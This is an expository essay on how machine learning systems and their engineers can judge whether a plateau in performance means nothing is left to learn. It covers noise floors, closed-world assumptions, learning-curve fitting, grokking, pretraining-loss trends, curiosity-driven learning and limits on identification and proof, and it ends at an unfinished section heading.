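# How a machine learning system can tell that nothing is left to learn from a mistaken belief that its domain is closed

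## What does it mean for a learner to have nothing more to learn?

A machine learning program gets better at a task by adjusting itself to examples. Its progress is usually quick at first, then slows and nearly stops. A stretch of training in which performance barely changes is called a plateau. A program may reach a plateau because it has learned everything there is to learn and its remaining errors are due to chance. It may also reach one because it has learned only what its examples, design or training method allow, while much of the task remains unlearned. Its score may be the same in both cases. Further training wastes money if only chance errors remain, but if part of the task is out of reach, the program is worse than its score suggests and something about it has to change.

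Suppose an email company trains a spam filter to sort incoming messages into spam and wanted mail. The filter is the learner. Its domain is everything the task covers, which here means every message a customer might receive, including kinds the filter has never received and cannot represent. Its data source is the process that supplies its observations, in this case customers marking by hand the mail they received last year. When a learner collects data by acting, its choices are also part of the data source. For example, if the filter moves a message to the junk folder and the customer never looks there, nobody corrects the label.

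This filter gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and labels the message as spam if the total passes a threshold. Its hypothesis class is the set of all rules of this form, one for each choice of weights. Training searches this class for weights with a low training loss, which is the average penalty for wrong or overconfident answers on the training messages. Some loss may remain even for the best possible predictor given the same inputs, whether or not that predictor belongs to the hypothesis class. This remaining loss is called the irreducible loss.

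After some months the filter's error rate, on fresh mail from the same source, levels off at 2%. What is the 2%?

### Four readings of a plateau

A learner's remaining error may be noise. Suppose that newsletters make up a tenth of all mail, and that a fifth of the people who receive one mark it as spam while the rest want it. The text can't be used to predict who will do which. The best possible spam filter lets every newsletter through and gets a fifth of a tenth of all messages wrong, which is 2%. If a filter makes no other mistakes on any mail in its domain, it has reached sufficiency, meaning that no further learning would improve it.

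The errors may instead be rare cases that the data source does contain. A kind of scam that makes up a fraction *p* of the mail appears about once in every 1/*p* messages, and learning to recognize it lowers the error rate by at most *p*. A kind ten times rarer takes ten times as many messages to appear and lowers the error rate by a tenth as much, so the improvement per message is a hundred times smaller. These ordinary diminishing returns make the error curve look flat, although more of the same mail would continue to lower it.

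More mail does not help a filter if the problem is in the learner. A filter that adds up word weights gives the same total to "pay Anna, not Ben" and "pay Ben, not Anna", though one may come from the boss and the other from a thief. A rule that uses word order could help tell them apart, but the filter's hypothesis class contains no such rule. Statisticians call a model misspecified when the truth lies outside its hypothesis class. A richer class does not guarantee a better filter, because the search may settle on poor weights, or the company may stop paying for computing time before the search finds better ones.

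The data source may also omit part of the domain. The support of a source is the set of cases to which it gives a probability above zero. If all the hand-marked mail was in English and the company then opens in Brazil, Portuguese messages lie outside the support, and the measured error rate of 2% is too low. Suppose Portuguese mail makes up 5% of the domain and the filter gets half of it wrong. The true error rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 50%, or 4.4%, but the measured rate stays at 2% because no Portuguese message is included in the measurement. The filter could therefore still have more to learn about the domain even if only noise remains in the English mail.

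A limited learner or a gap in the data source is not in itself a mistake. For example, a company that knows its filter has processed only English can have a person review Portuguese mail. Mistaken closure occurs when the learner or its operators treat the part of the domain already reached as the whole, and so dismiss the 2% as noise. Since the filter has no beliefs about its plateau, the mistake consists of ending training, not looking for other kinds of mail, and letting the program keep confidently classifying messages unlike any it has processed.

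Having nothing more to learn is also different from having learned enough. Customers may be content with a 2% error rate, and the company may stop there even though it knows that rare scams remain. That is a judgement about whether further improvement is worthwhile, and it requires no belief about what is left to learn. A filter at the noise floor can still be useless. If a hospital's filter loses 2% of its appointment letters, learning more from the same text won't fix the problem.

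### Chance and ignorance

Researchers divide a learner's uncertainty into two types. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance and remains even for someone who knows the true process, as with the split among newsletter readers. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the learner's ignorance of the true process, and it is high for a filter that has processed only two examples of a new kind of scam.

*DEUP* (2021), a paper on predicting epistemic uncertainty, traces a learner's expected loss to sources that line up with this division. Write *f\** for the best possible predictor, *h\** for the best one in the hypothesis class, *h* for the one that training actually found, and *R* for expected loss. Then

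$$R(h) = R(f^*) + [R(h^*) - R(f^*)] + [R(h) - R(h^*)]$$

*R*(*f\**) is the irreducible loss, which is aleatoric. The two brackets are epistemic. The middle one is the loss added when the model class does not contain the truth, and a better class lowers it. The last one comes mostly from having too little data, though ending the search early also adds to it. If *R* is an average over what the data source supplies, the Portuguese mail contributes nothing to the sum, because a kind of message with probability zero adds zero to every term.

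Many researchers in effect set the middle bracket to zero. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) observes that because deep neural networks are so flexible, people tacitly assume the hypothesis class is large enough to contain the truth. A standard survey, Hüllermeier and Waegeman's *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), grants that a neural network's class is very large but warns that this assumption amounts to neglecting the risk of misspecification. A larger class also gives the learner more candidates to choose among, so its uncertainty about the right one tends to be high when data are sparse. Enlarging the class thus shifts error from the middle bracket to the last, and it does not help with mail that the source never supplies.

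The noise floor depends on the inputs, so a claim of sufficiency means only that the learner has nothing more to learn from those inputs. More examples don't reduce aleatoric uncertainty, but *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty together, points out that measuring more features of each example can, though this sometimes increases epistemic uncertainty. If the company gives its filter a list of each customer's subscriptions, much of the newsletter noise becomes predictable. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible only "within the chosen modelling framework". *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) remarks that in a deterministic universe, anyone who counts the choice of features as part of the model would have to attribute all aleatoric uncertainty to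 ignorance.

Many authors define epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more data would remove, but *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) divides it into uncertainty that more data from the same source would remove and uncertainty that can be removed only by changing the source.

### Closed worlds and open worlds

Database researchers met the problem of closure in the 1970s, without any learning involved. An airline's database lists the flights that exist. If it has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, a clerk concludes that the flight does not go there, although no entry rules it out. In *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977 report, 1978 book chapter), Reiter named the principle behind this inference the closed-world assumption, which treats whatever does not follow from the recorded facts as false. Under the open-world assumption, a missing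 entry means only that the answer is unknown.

Reiter's small example has four teachers and three students, with four of the twelve possible pairings on record. Under the open-world assumption, asking who does not teach student B returns an empty list, because no entry establishes that any teacher does not. Under the closed-world assumption, the answer is the two teachers with no entry for B, as anyone asking would expect. The closed-world assumption also saves space because negative facts, which usually far outnumber positive ones, don't have to be stored. Nobody could list all the pairs of cities that an airline does not connect, for example.

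The closed-world assumption requires a record with no gaps. If nobody knows whether Air Canada flies directly from Vancouver to Chicago, the entry stays blank, as Reiter explains in *On Reasoning by Default*. Under the assumption, that blank counts as a "no", even if the flight exists. Partial knowledge can also lead to a contradiction. If the record shows only that a flight lands in either Boston or Paris, neither city follows from it, so the assumption makes both false, which contradicts the record. Reiter proved that a large class of databases, those without such either-or entries, avoids this contradiction. The assumption is sensible for an airline timetable because the airline draws the timetable up to be complete.

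A companion assumption treats the list of things as complete, rather than the list of facts. Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, called the assumption that the only individuals are those in the database domain closure. An ordinary classifier has a similar assumption built in. Its probabilities add up to one over a fixed list of labels, so it has to assign one of those labels even to a case of an unlisted kind. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, give the examples of a new disease in medical images and a new species in wildlife photographs, which such a system labels as a disease or species already on its list. They define open-world AI as the study of systems that must detect and adapt to sudden changes that their designers did not anticipate or their training data did not cover, with little time and few examples.

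"Closed world" also has a looser meaning in machine learning. Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, uses it for the assumption that the training data adequately represent the cases a system will meet, and distinguishes this from the closed-world assumption in logic. Where Xu's assumption holds, more data can reduce errors. The filter's 2% is a closed-world figure in Xu's sense because it describes the domain only if the domain resembles last year's mail.

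### Why a fixed model needs a small world

A learner cannot do without some such assumption. Two rules may agree on every English message and disagree on every Portuguese one, and the English mail gives no reason to prefer either. Xu cites the "no free lunch" theorem, a result from optimisation theory, to argue that nobody can call one learned rule better than another without some assumption about future cases.

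Probability makes the need explicit. A learner that follows Bayes' rule begins with a list of hypotheses, gives each a prior probability, and revises it when data *D* arrive:

$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(D \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

The sum runs over every hypothesis on the list, so the list must exist before the calculation starts. A hypothesis missing from the list has a prior of zero, and no data can raise its probability. Suppose the filter allows only two hypotheses about a sender, that 1% of the sender's mail is spam or that 10% is, and starts with even odds. The true rate is 50%. After twenty messages, ten of them spam, the odds in favour of 10% are nearly four billion to one. The learner is now almost certain of a false hypothesis because the only alternative on its list fits the data even worse.

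Adding "something else" to a list of hypotheses is hard because Bayes' rule needs the probability of the data under each hypothesis, and "something else" does not specify one. Hüllermeier and Waegeman consider uncertainty about which of several hypothesis classes is right, but that requires a list of classes, which can also be incomplete.

The statistician Leonard Savage gave this style of reasoning its classic axioms in *Foundations of Statistics* (1954), but he restricted it to what he called small worlds. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, explains the restriction with two proverbs Savage used. In a small world, people can look before they leap, because they can examine in advance every piece of information that might arrive and what it would imply. In a large world, they have to cross some bridges when they come to them. Savage thought it "preposterous" to apply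 the theory in large worlds. In a passage quoted in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), he said that even planning a picnic or playing chess by the theory's principle is beyond human power.

Chess and the picnic fail for different reasons. Chess has complete rules, so no new kind of move can turn up, and Binmore counts games as small worlds almost by definition, but there is far too much to work through. A picnic has no complete list of what might matter. A learner can be in either position, and Huttegger observes in *Large Worlds* (2017) that standard models of learning assume away the picnic's difficulty by working within a fixed framework. For example, reinforcement learning, in which a learner improves by trial and reward, takes the possible acts and outcomes as given.

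Binmore's own example is from geometry. Greek geometers who measured triangles in a field would have found that the angles add up to very nearly 180°, and could have attributed any discrepancy to their instruments. But on a globe, a triangle with one corner at the North Pole and two on the equator, a quarter of the way round from each other, has three right angles, which add up to 270°. On the Earth, the angles of a triangle of one square kilometre exceed 180° by only about five thousandths of an arcsecond, so measuring more triangles in the same field would only have confirmed the 180° rule.

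## What does a flat learning curve show?

A learning curve plots a learner's performance against the resources it uses, such as examples, training steps or computing time. When the spam filter's error rate levels off at 2%, the company's engineers look at this curve first. In their survey *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, Mohr and van Rijn (2022) distinguish two kinds. An observation curve plots performance against the number of training examples, so the learner has more information at each point than at the one before. An iteration curve plots performance as the learner goes over the same examples repeatedly. If an iteration curve goes flat, the learner may have learned all it can from those examples, but new ones might still help.

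Most learning curves converge to a value, which Mohr and van Rijn call the learner's limit performance. The saturation point is the point after which the curve stays within some small chosen distance of that limit. They use "plateau" only for the part of the curve after the saturation point, and call earlier flat stretches "intermediate plateaus". Nobody can tell the two apart from the flat stretch alone, because the saturation point depends on the limit, and the limit depends on training that has not happened yet.

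The limit is also specific to one learner and one data source. It leaves out cases the source never supplies, such as the Portuguese mail, and it includes any loss from the filter's limited hypothesis class. So even an engineer who knew the limit exactly would not know how much of it was noise.

### Estimating the floor

Engineers can try to work out the limit by fitting a formula to the part of the curve they have measured. The usual one is a power law with a constant added:

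$$L(n) = E + A\,n^{-\alpha}$$

*L*(*n*) is the loss after *n* examples and *E* is the floor. *A* sets the size of the loss above the floor, and *α* sets how quickly that loss shrinks as examples are added. Ten times as many examples remove 60% of the loss above the floor if *α* is 0.4, but only 21% if *α* is 0.1.

Take a fast learner with the curve 2 + *n*^(−0.4) and a slow learner with the curve 1.49 + 1.143 *n*^(−0.1).

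| Examples | Loss of the fast learner | Loss of the slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.398 | 2.398 |
| 100 | 2.158 | 2.211 |
| 1,000 | 2.063 | 2.063 |
| 10,000 | 2.025 | 1.945 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.004 | 1.777 |
| No limit | 2 | 1.49 |

Between 10 and 1,000 examples, the two curves stay within about 2.5% of each other. If the measurements vary by a few per cent, as they easily do with small samples, an engineer cannot tell which curve they came from. But at 1,000 examples the fast learner has 0.06 left to gain, while the slow learner has 0.57. To come within 0.05 of its floor, the fast learner needs about 1,800 examples and the slow learner needs about 39 trillion.

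Over a limited range, the effects of a lower floor, *E*, and a smaller exponent nearly cancel out. *E* is the value the curve approaches as the number of examples goes to infinity, so every real measurement contains *E* plus something else. Only the bend of the curve separates the two contributions, and here the bends differ by at most 0.055. Averaging repeated measurements helps, but a longer range helps more, since the difference grows to 0.08 at 10,000 examples and 0.23 at a million.

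Measuring the gain from the next batch of data does not solve this problem. Mohr and van Rijn define a "pre-exponential point", the smallest sample size at which multiplying the data by a fixed factor improves performance by less than a chosen amount. Suppose the engineer stops once doubling the data would lower the loss by less than 0.04. At 1,000 examples both learners have passed that point, because the next doubling would lower the fast learner's loss by 0.015 and the slow learner's by 0.038. This rule may be a good way to decide how much to spend, but it doesn't show how much is left to learn.

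Estimates of the floor have changed for real systems too, in one case without any new experiment. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) fitted a formula of this type to language models, with one shrinking term for model size and another for the amount of text, and estimated a floor of 1.69. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered data from a plot in the first paper, fitted the same formula again and got 1.82. For a model with 70 billion adjustable weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), the remaining possible improvement is about 0.25 under the first fit and about 0.16 under the second.

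### Curves that start to fall again

The formula is itself a small hypothesis class containing only smooth curves that keep flattening, so it can't predict a late drop in error, whatever the measurements. This is reasonable for many learners. Mohr and van Rijn report that most observation curves flatten steadily, and that the exceptions come mainly from deep learning, where the error sometimes rises and then falls again.

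The best-known late drop is "grokking", which Power, Burda and colleagues described in *Grokking* (2022). They trained small neural networks on tables of arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock. For division on a clock with 97 hours, a network was given half the table and had to fill in the rest. Within 1,000 training steps, it got nearly all the entries it was given right. Its answers for the missing entries barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and became nearly perfect only at close to a million. An engineer who stopped at 50,000 steps would have concluded that the network could memorize entries but not learn division.

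Later work found that the network was still changing during the flat stretch. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analysed a network trained to add numbers as if on a 113-hour clock. It had learned to represent numbers as rotations around a circle and to combine the rotations. This mechanism grew gradually while memorized answers still dominated the output. Test performance jumped only when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorized answers. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue that the general method takes longer to learn but gives equally confident answers with smaller weights, so the penalty eventually pushes the network towards it.

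Nanda and colleagues could also track this hidden progress. For instance, they removed the network's rotation mechanism at different stages of training and measured how much worse it did on its training entries. The damage increased while the ordinary test curve was still flat. But they could build this measure only because they had already worked out the network's final solution, and an engineer watching an unexplained plateau doesn't know what solution to look for.

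Curves for larger models can also have breaks. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that joins several power laws with smooth bends. It fits many curves that a single power law does not, but it can't reliably predict a sharp break well beyond the measured range, because such a break has almost no effect on the earlier points.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

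Large language models recently began improving again after a plateau that many people had taken for a limit. Developers first pretrain such a model by training it to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A loss of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of 40% for the right token, and a loss of 0.76 to 47%.

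In late 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relayed press reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all disappointed with their latest large training runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a large model released in February 2025, disappointed many people. The research group Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, released that summer, used less pretraining than GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* argued that this was a pause, because companies had found cheaper ways to improve their models and were short of chips. Epoch's Josh You estimated that a run on the old schedule would have needed at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips that OpenAI had at the start of 2025.

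*Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, published the company's measurements of its models since GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT. OpenAI tested them on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it is now below 0.8. Most of the drop since GPT-4 is recent. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that GPT-5.2 did little better than GPT-4, despite coming almost three years later.

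In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would have taken more than six years at the earlier rate and takes about eleven months at the later one.

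Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. Under the power law, multiplying resources by a given factor always removes the same fraction of the remaining loss above the floor, so each reduction is smaller than the last. Suppose a company's yearly growth in computing power removes 10% of that remaining loss. If the loss starts 0.5 above the floor, it falls by 0.050 in the first year, 0.045 in the second and 0.041 in the third. For the loss to fall seven times as fast under the same law, resources that had been doubling every year would have to grow at least 128-fold a year. Better training methods count towards that growth, because they reach the same loss with less computing power.

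OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation of its research. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) gives a similar account, in which two years of research results arrived at the same time as a scale-up that had been delayed by two years. The commenter does not claim to know that this is right, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation. This account fits the shortage of chips and makes the old plateau much less mysterious.

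OpenAI plotted its losses by date, and Raschka would still like to see them plotted against the computing power used in training. If a company stops training larger models for two years, its curve plotted by date goes flat over those two years, even if larger models would have reached a lower loss. GPT-4.5, which was larger than the models around it, did reach a lower loss.

The data source can change as well. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of the public model designs and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. At the largest scale they tried, better data had cut the computing power needed for a given benchmark performance 12-fold, and better models 3.7-fold. A learning curve fitted to one year's collection would not have shown how much the next year's could improve performance.

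OpenAI's record has weaknesses. Thezvi mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer produces longer tokens, which are each harder to predict, so without a correction the progress between those two models would look smaller than it was. That change came in 2024 and can't explain the drop in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Thezvi doubts this but grants that the set of test code is small. Microsoft has since reported a similar loss, 0.819, for its own model on the same code with the same tokenizer.

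None of this establishes the lowest loss a model could reach. OpenAI accepts that a loss of zero is impossible, since nobody could predict every token of its code with certainty, but it does not know how much of the remaining loss is noise. It expects the loss to fall more slowly as it nears the minimum, while smaller reductions correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. If that is right, each further reduction will matter most when the curve looks flattest.

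A flat loss curve can also hide improvement that comes from a later stage of training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which have about the same pretraining loss but score 127 and 149 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but scored only 137, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post. Anyone who tracked only the loss would have missed most of the gains in OpenAI's models in those years.

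### Testing whether training has stopped helping

In practice, engineers rarely estimate a floor. They save the network's weights every few rounds of training and continue until they decide that the network has stopped improving or a simple stopping rule is met. Then they go back to the saved version that did best on validation data, examples set aside for checking. Terry and colleagues (2021), in *Statistically Significant Stopping of Neural Network Training*, note that stopping late doesn't reduce the final accuracy, because the engineers use the best saved version anyway. But it wastes computing time, which adds up when they train many networks at once.

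Terry and colleagues proposed a statistical significance test for whether a network has stopped learning. In their experiments, it matched the accuracy of the most accurate stopping rules with at most 77% as many training rounds. Rules that stopped training sooner produced appreciably less accurate networks. The test seems to work well for its purpose, which is to save time without losing accuracy.

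A significance test cannot establish that a learner has reached its limit, however, because it can miss a small improvement. How small an improvement it can detect depends on the amount of validation data. Suppose the company checks its spam filter on 10,000 fresh messages before and after a month of training. With an error rate near 2%, the difference between the two checks would vary by about 0.2 percentage points by chance alone. A real improvement from 2.0% to 1.9% is smaller than that, so the test would probably miss it. Each check would need roughly 150,000 messages for such an improvement to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for significance.

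Simple versions of these tests also assume that successive scores fluctuate independently. The scores are not fully independent, because neighbouring versions of a network share most of their weights and engineers usually score them on the same validation examples. Anyone who stops training for good because of the result also assumes that the next stretch of training will resemble the last one. In the grokking experiment, a test at 50,000 steps could have correctly found no significant improvement on the missing entries over tens of thousands of steps, but that result would not have predicted what happened over the next million.

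### Learning progress and the noisy television

Some machine learning systems use their own learning curves to decide what to study next, and they treat a flat curve as a reason to study something else. This idea comes from research on artificial curiosity, where a program has to explore without external rewards for particular achievements.

A simple way to make a program curious is to reward it for reaching situations it predicts badly. It then looks for surprises, but it also gets stuck on anything random. The standard example is a television showing static, which stays surprising however long the program watches. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, put a television into a simulated maze and gave their agent a remote control that switched to a random channel. The agent learned to reach the maze's goal far more slowly than without the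 television.

Schmidhuber had already proposed a remedy in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), which was to reward the learner for improvement in its predictions instead of for bad predictions. If *e*(*t*) is its average recent error on some activity and *w* is the length of the comparison period, the learning progress is

$$LP(t) = e(t-w) - e(t)$$

Static gives equally large errors before and after learning, so progress is zero and the learner moves on. It also moves on from whatever it has mastered, where both errors are small. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) describes a robot dog on a baby's play mat that used this measure of progress. The program sorted the robot's situations into groups, tracked progress in each, and mostly chose actions where its predictions were improving fastest. Over time the robot moved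 from simple activities to more complicated ones without anyone setting the order.

Learning progress is an excellent guide to where a system should spend its next hour, but a lack of progress doesn't show that nothing is left to learn. Imagine a robot with three screens. One repeats a pattern that the robot has mastered, another shows static, and the third shows questions about division modulo 97, for which the robot has only memorized the answers to earlier questions. Its progress on all three is zero. The robot should leave the pattern and the static for good, but it may be 50,000 training steps away from a breakthrough on division.

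The size of the error helps only to separate the mastered pattern from the other two screens, because the pattern has no noise in it. A spam filter whose only remaining errors are unpredictable newsletters could have the same error rate as one that has missed a usable clue. An engineer could tell them apart by error rate alone only by already knowing the noise level, which is what the engineer is trying to find out.

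Some subjects give no progress because the learner lacks a prerequisite. A child who can't yet multiply will make no headway with long division, but may do well after learning multiplication elsewhere. The robot dog's program sometimes chose actions at random, which can lead a learner back to an abandoned activity that has since become learnable. But random returns don't determine how long the learner should stay, and the grokking network needed a great many steps on one task before its progress became visible. Language models in reinforcement training can also make no progress for a time on problems that they later solve. Even the static could be the output of a short program, which a learner with enough computing power could predict.

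## Can a learner prove that nothing is left to learn?

A learning curve records only past performance, so only a proof could show what further training would achieve. To prove that the spam filter has reached sufficiency, its engineers would have to show that the domain contains no kinds of mail the filter has yet to learn, and that its remaining errors follow no pattern a better rule could use. These claims need separate proofs because the first concerns mail that has never arrived, while the second concerns mail already on file.

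### Guessing a hidden set of numbers

In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied whether a learner could work out the grammar of a language from example sentences alone. A guessing game shows the main idea. Someone secretly picks a set of whole numbers and reads out its members one at a time. They can come in any order and repeat, but every member must appear eventually. After each number, the learner guesses the set.

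If the rules allow any finite set, a good strategy is to guess exactly the numbers that have come up so far. If the hidden set is {3, 8, 20}, the learner might guess {8}, then {3, 8}, then {3, 8, 20}, and it will never change its guess again. Gold called this identification in the limit, which means that the learner's guess is right from some point on. But the learner can't tell when it has reached that point. However many numbers it has seen, all of them 3, 8 or 20, the hidden set could still be {3, 8, 20, 21}, because 21 may not have come up yet.

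Now suppose the learner knows that the set has exactly three members. Once three different numbers have come up, only one set fits, and the learner can announce its answer and stop. This is finite identification, in which the learner guesses once, and only after the observations have ruled out every alternative.

The two learners can receive the same numbers and make the same guess, but only the second can be certain, because it assumes that the set has exactly three members. If the set has a fourth member, the learner stops after three numbers, certain of a wrong answer. If it knows only that the set has at most three members, it can still be certain after three different numbers, but if the set has just two, it can never rule out a third.

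Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?*, give the general condition for finite identification. Write *O*ₛ for the set of all observations that can occur if hypothesis *s* is true. A definite finite tell-tale for *s* is a finite set of observations *D*ₛ, all of them in *O*ₛ, such that

$$D_s \subseteq O_t \;\Rightarrow\; t = s$$

for every hypothesis *t* that the learner considers. In other words, the observations in *D*ₛ could all occur together only if *s* is true. A learner can finitely identify the truth exactly when every hypothesis has a tell-tale of this kind. In the game with exactly three members, the three numbers are the tell-tale. In the game with any finite set, no hypothesis has one, because any list of members also fits a larger set.

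The smallest example in the paper has two hypotheses, one allowing the observations *p* and *q* and the other allowing only *q*. If *q* is the arrival of an English message and *p* the arrival of a Portuguese one, a single Portuguese message proves that the source supplies both languages. But "English only" has no tell-tale, since a source that supplies both languages can also supply any number of English messages. Every hypothesis that the domain ends at a certain point lacks a tell-tale if the learner also considers a domain that extends further. A learner that doesn't consider one can become certain very quickly and may be wrong.

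Being told what is absent, such as "21 is not in the set", would help the learner. If it had only finitely many sets to choose from, every hypothesis would then have a tell-tale, because one observation would be enough to rule out each rival. This no longer works with infinitely many possible sets, because ruling out 21 still leaves 22, 23 and so on. Ordinary data rarely contain such denials anyway. An airline can announce that it does not fly to Toulouse, but nobody sends an email to say that there are no other kinds of email.

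If the rules of the game also allow an infinite set, even identification in the limit can become impossible. Gold proved that no learner can identify every finite set and also the set of all whole numbers. The person reading out the numbers can repeat 1 until the learner guesses {1}, which must happen eventually because the hidden set might be {1}. The person then adds 2 and repeats 1 and 2 until the learner guesses {1, 2}, then adds 3, and so on. They eventually read out every whole number, so the right answer is the set of all whole numbers, but the learner keeps changing its guess forever. A learner in this game that can't rule out either a finite domain or an infinite one therefore has no method that is sure to settle on the truth.

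A poor method can also fail on a problem that other methods solve. Baccini and colleagues study minimal revision, a way of updating beliefs that changes them as little as possible. Suppose a company considers three hypotheses about its mail, "only English", "only Portuguese" and "both", and ranks "both" last. After an English message, minimal revision moves the most plausible hypothesis that fits the message, "only English", to the top. After a Portuguese message it moves "only Portuguese" to the top, and the next English message moves "only English" back. The company's belief keeps switching forever and never reaches "both". Ranking "both" higher doesn't help, because the method could then never settle on a single language when only one is in use. A method that permanently rules out every hypothesis an observation contradicts would reach "both" after one message in each language.

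### Refuting and verifying

Philosophers describe the same limits as the difference between refuting and verifying a hypothesis. Kevin Kelly developed this approach in a 1996 book, and Oliver Schulte sets out its definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Basic Formal Definitions*. A data stream is an endless sequence of observations, and a background assumption is a set of data streams the inquirer considers possible. A method is reliable if, on every stream in that set, it eventually adopts the correct hypothesis and never drops it. It may fail on any stream outside the set.

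In Schulte's main example, one blue emerald refutes the hypothesis that all emeralds are green, but no number of green ones verifies it, because the next could be blue. "The source supplies only English mail" has the same form, and so does "this plateau is the last", which a single later improvement would refute. The negations of these hypotheses can be verified but not refuted. One Portuguese message verifies that the source supplies something besides English, but no number of English messages refutes it.

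Some hypotheses can be neither verified nor refuted by a finite number of observations. One is the claim that all but finitely many ravens are black, since any finite run of black or white ravens might be an exception. Another is the claim that a learner will improve only finitely many more times. If an inquirer can assume that the ravens eventually become all black or all nonblack, going by the colour of the latest raven will still lead to the right hypothesis, though the inquirer may switch hypotheses any number of times first.

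A limit on mind changes can sometimes give certainty. In Schulte's emerald problem, the background assumption is that emeralds may switch from green to blue once and never switch back. A learner that guesses "all green" until it meets a blue emerald therefore changes its mind at most once. It can be certain after that change but never before it. Similarly, a learner that knows the hidden set has at most three members, and starts by guessing the empty set, can change its guess at most three times. It becomes certain only if it makes all three changes.

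This is a reason to look for counterexamples instead of more confirmations. With suitable assumptions about how the source picks its cases, a long run of English mail may make closure more probable, but it cannot prove it, whereas a single counterexample disproves it. A learner can even refute its own hypothesis class if it meets data that no hypothesis in the class allows.

### Proving that the rest is noise

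Even if the engineers somehow knew that the filter had received every kind of mail, they would still have to prove that its remaining errors are noise. For that they need a definition of noise that applies to data already on file, and the standard one comes from compression. The Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*x*) of a string *x* of 0s and 1s is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x* and stops. A million alternating 0s and 1s have a very low complexity, because a short loop prints them. If a string has no pattern, the shortest program has to contain the string itself, so it is about as long as the string. The choice of programming language changes *K* by at most a fixed amount, however long the string is.

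*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains how this leads to a definition of randomness. A string of *n* bits is *c*-random if *K*(*x*) > *n* − *c*, meaning no program shortens it by *c* bits or more. Nearly all strings are random in this sense, because there are too few short programs to print them. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by 10 bits.

But nobody can prove that any particular long string is random. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that every consistent formal system has a limit *L* beyond which it contains no proof that *K*(*x*) > *L* for any specific string *x*. Imagine a program that checks all possible proofs in order, stops at the first one that establishes *K*(*x*) > 1,000,000 for some string *x*, and prints that string. The program needs little more than a proof checker and the number one million, so it might be a few thousand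 bits long. If it stopped, it would have printed a string that only programs longer than a million bits can print, so the search can never succeed. According to Finzi and colleagues, *L* is often no more than a few thousand on typical machines, although leading AI models encode terabytes of information.

Chaitin's theorem creates the same asymmetry as the emeralds. A shorter program that prints the data proves that they have a pattern, but failing to find one doesn't prove that they have none. For the newsletters that a fifth of readers mark as spam, a code that uses only this rate needs about 0.72 bits per decision, or 7,200 bits for 10,000 decisions. To prove that the text of the newsletters doesn't help, the engineers would have to prove that no program much shorter than 7,200 bits could print the decisions when given the text. Such a lower bound on complexity is above the usual limit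 of what can be proved.

They could instead reason from how the data arose. If each reader decided by rolling a die in private, the text would be useless for predicting the result. But this proof would depend on an assumption about the source, just as the proof in the number game depended on the set having three members.

### Noise that a short program makes

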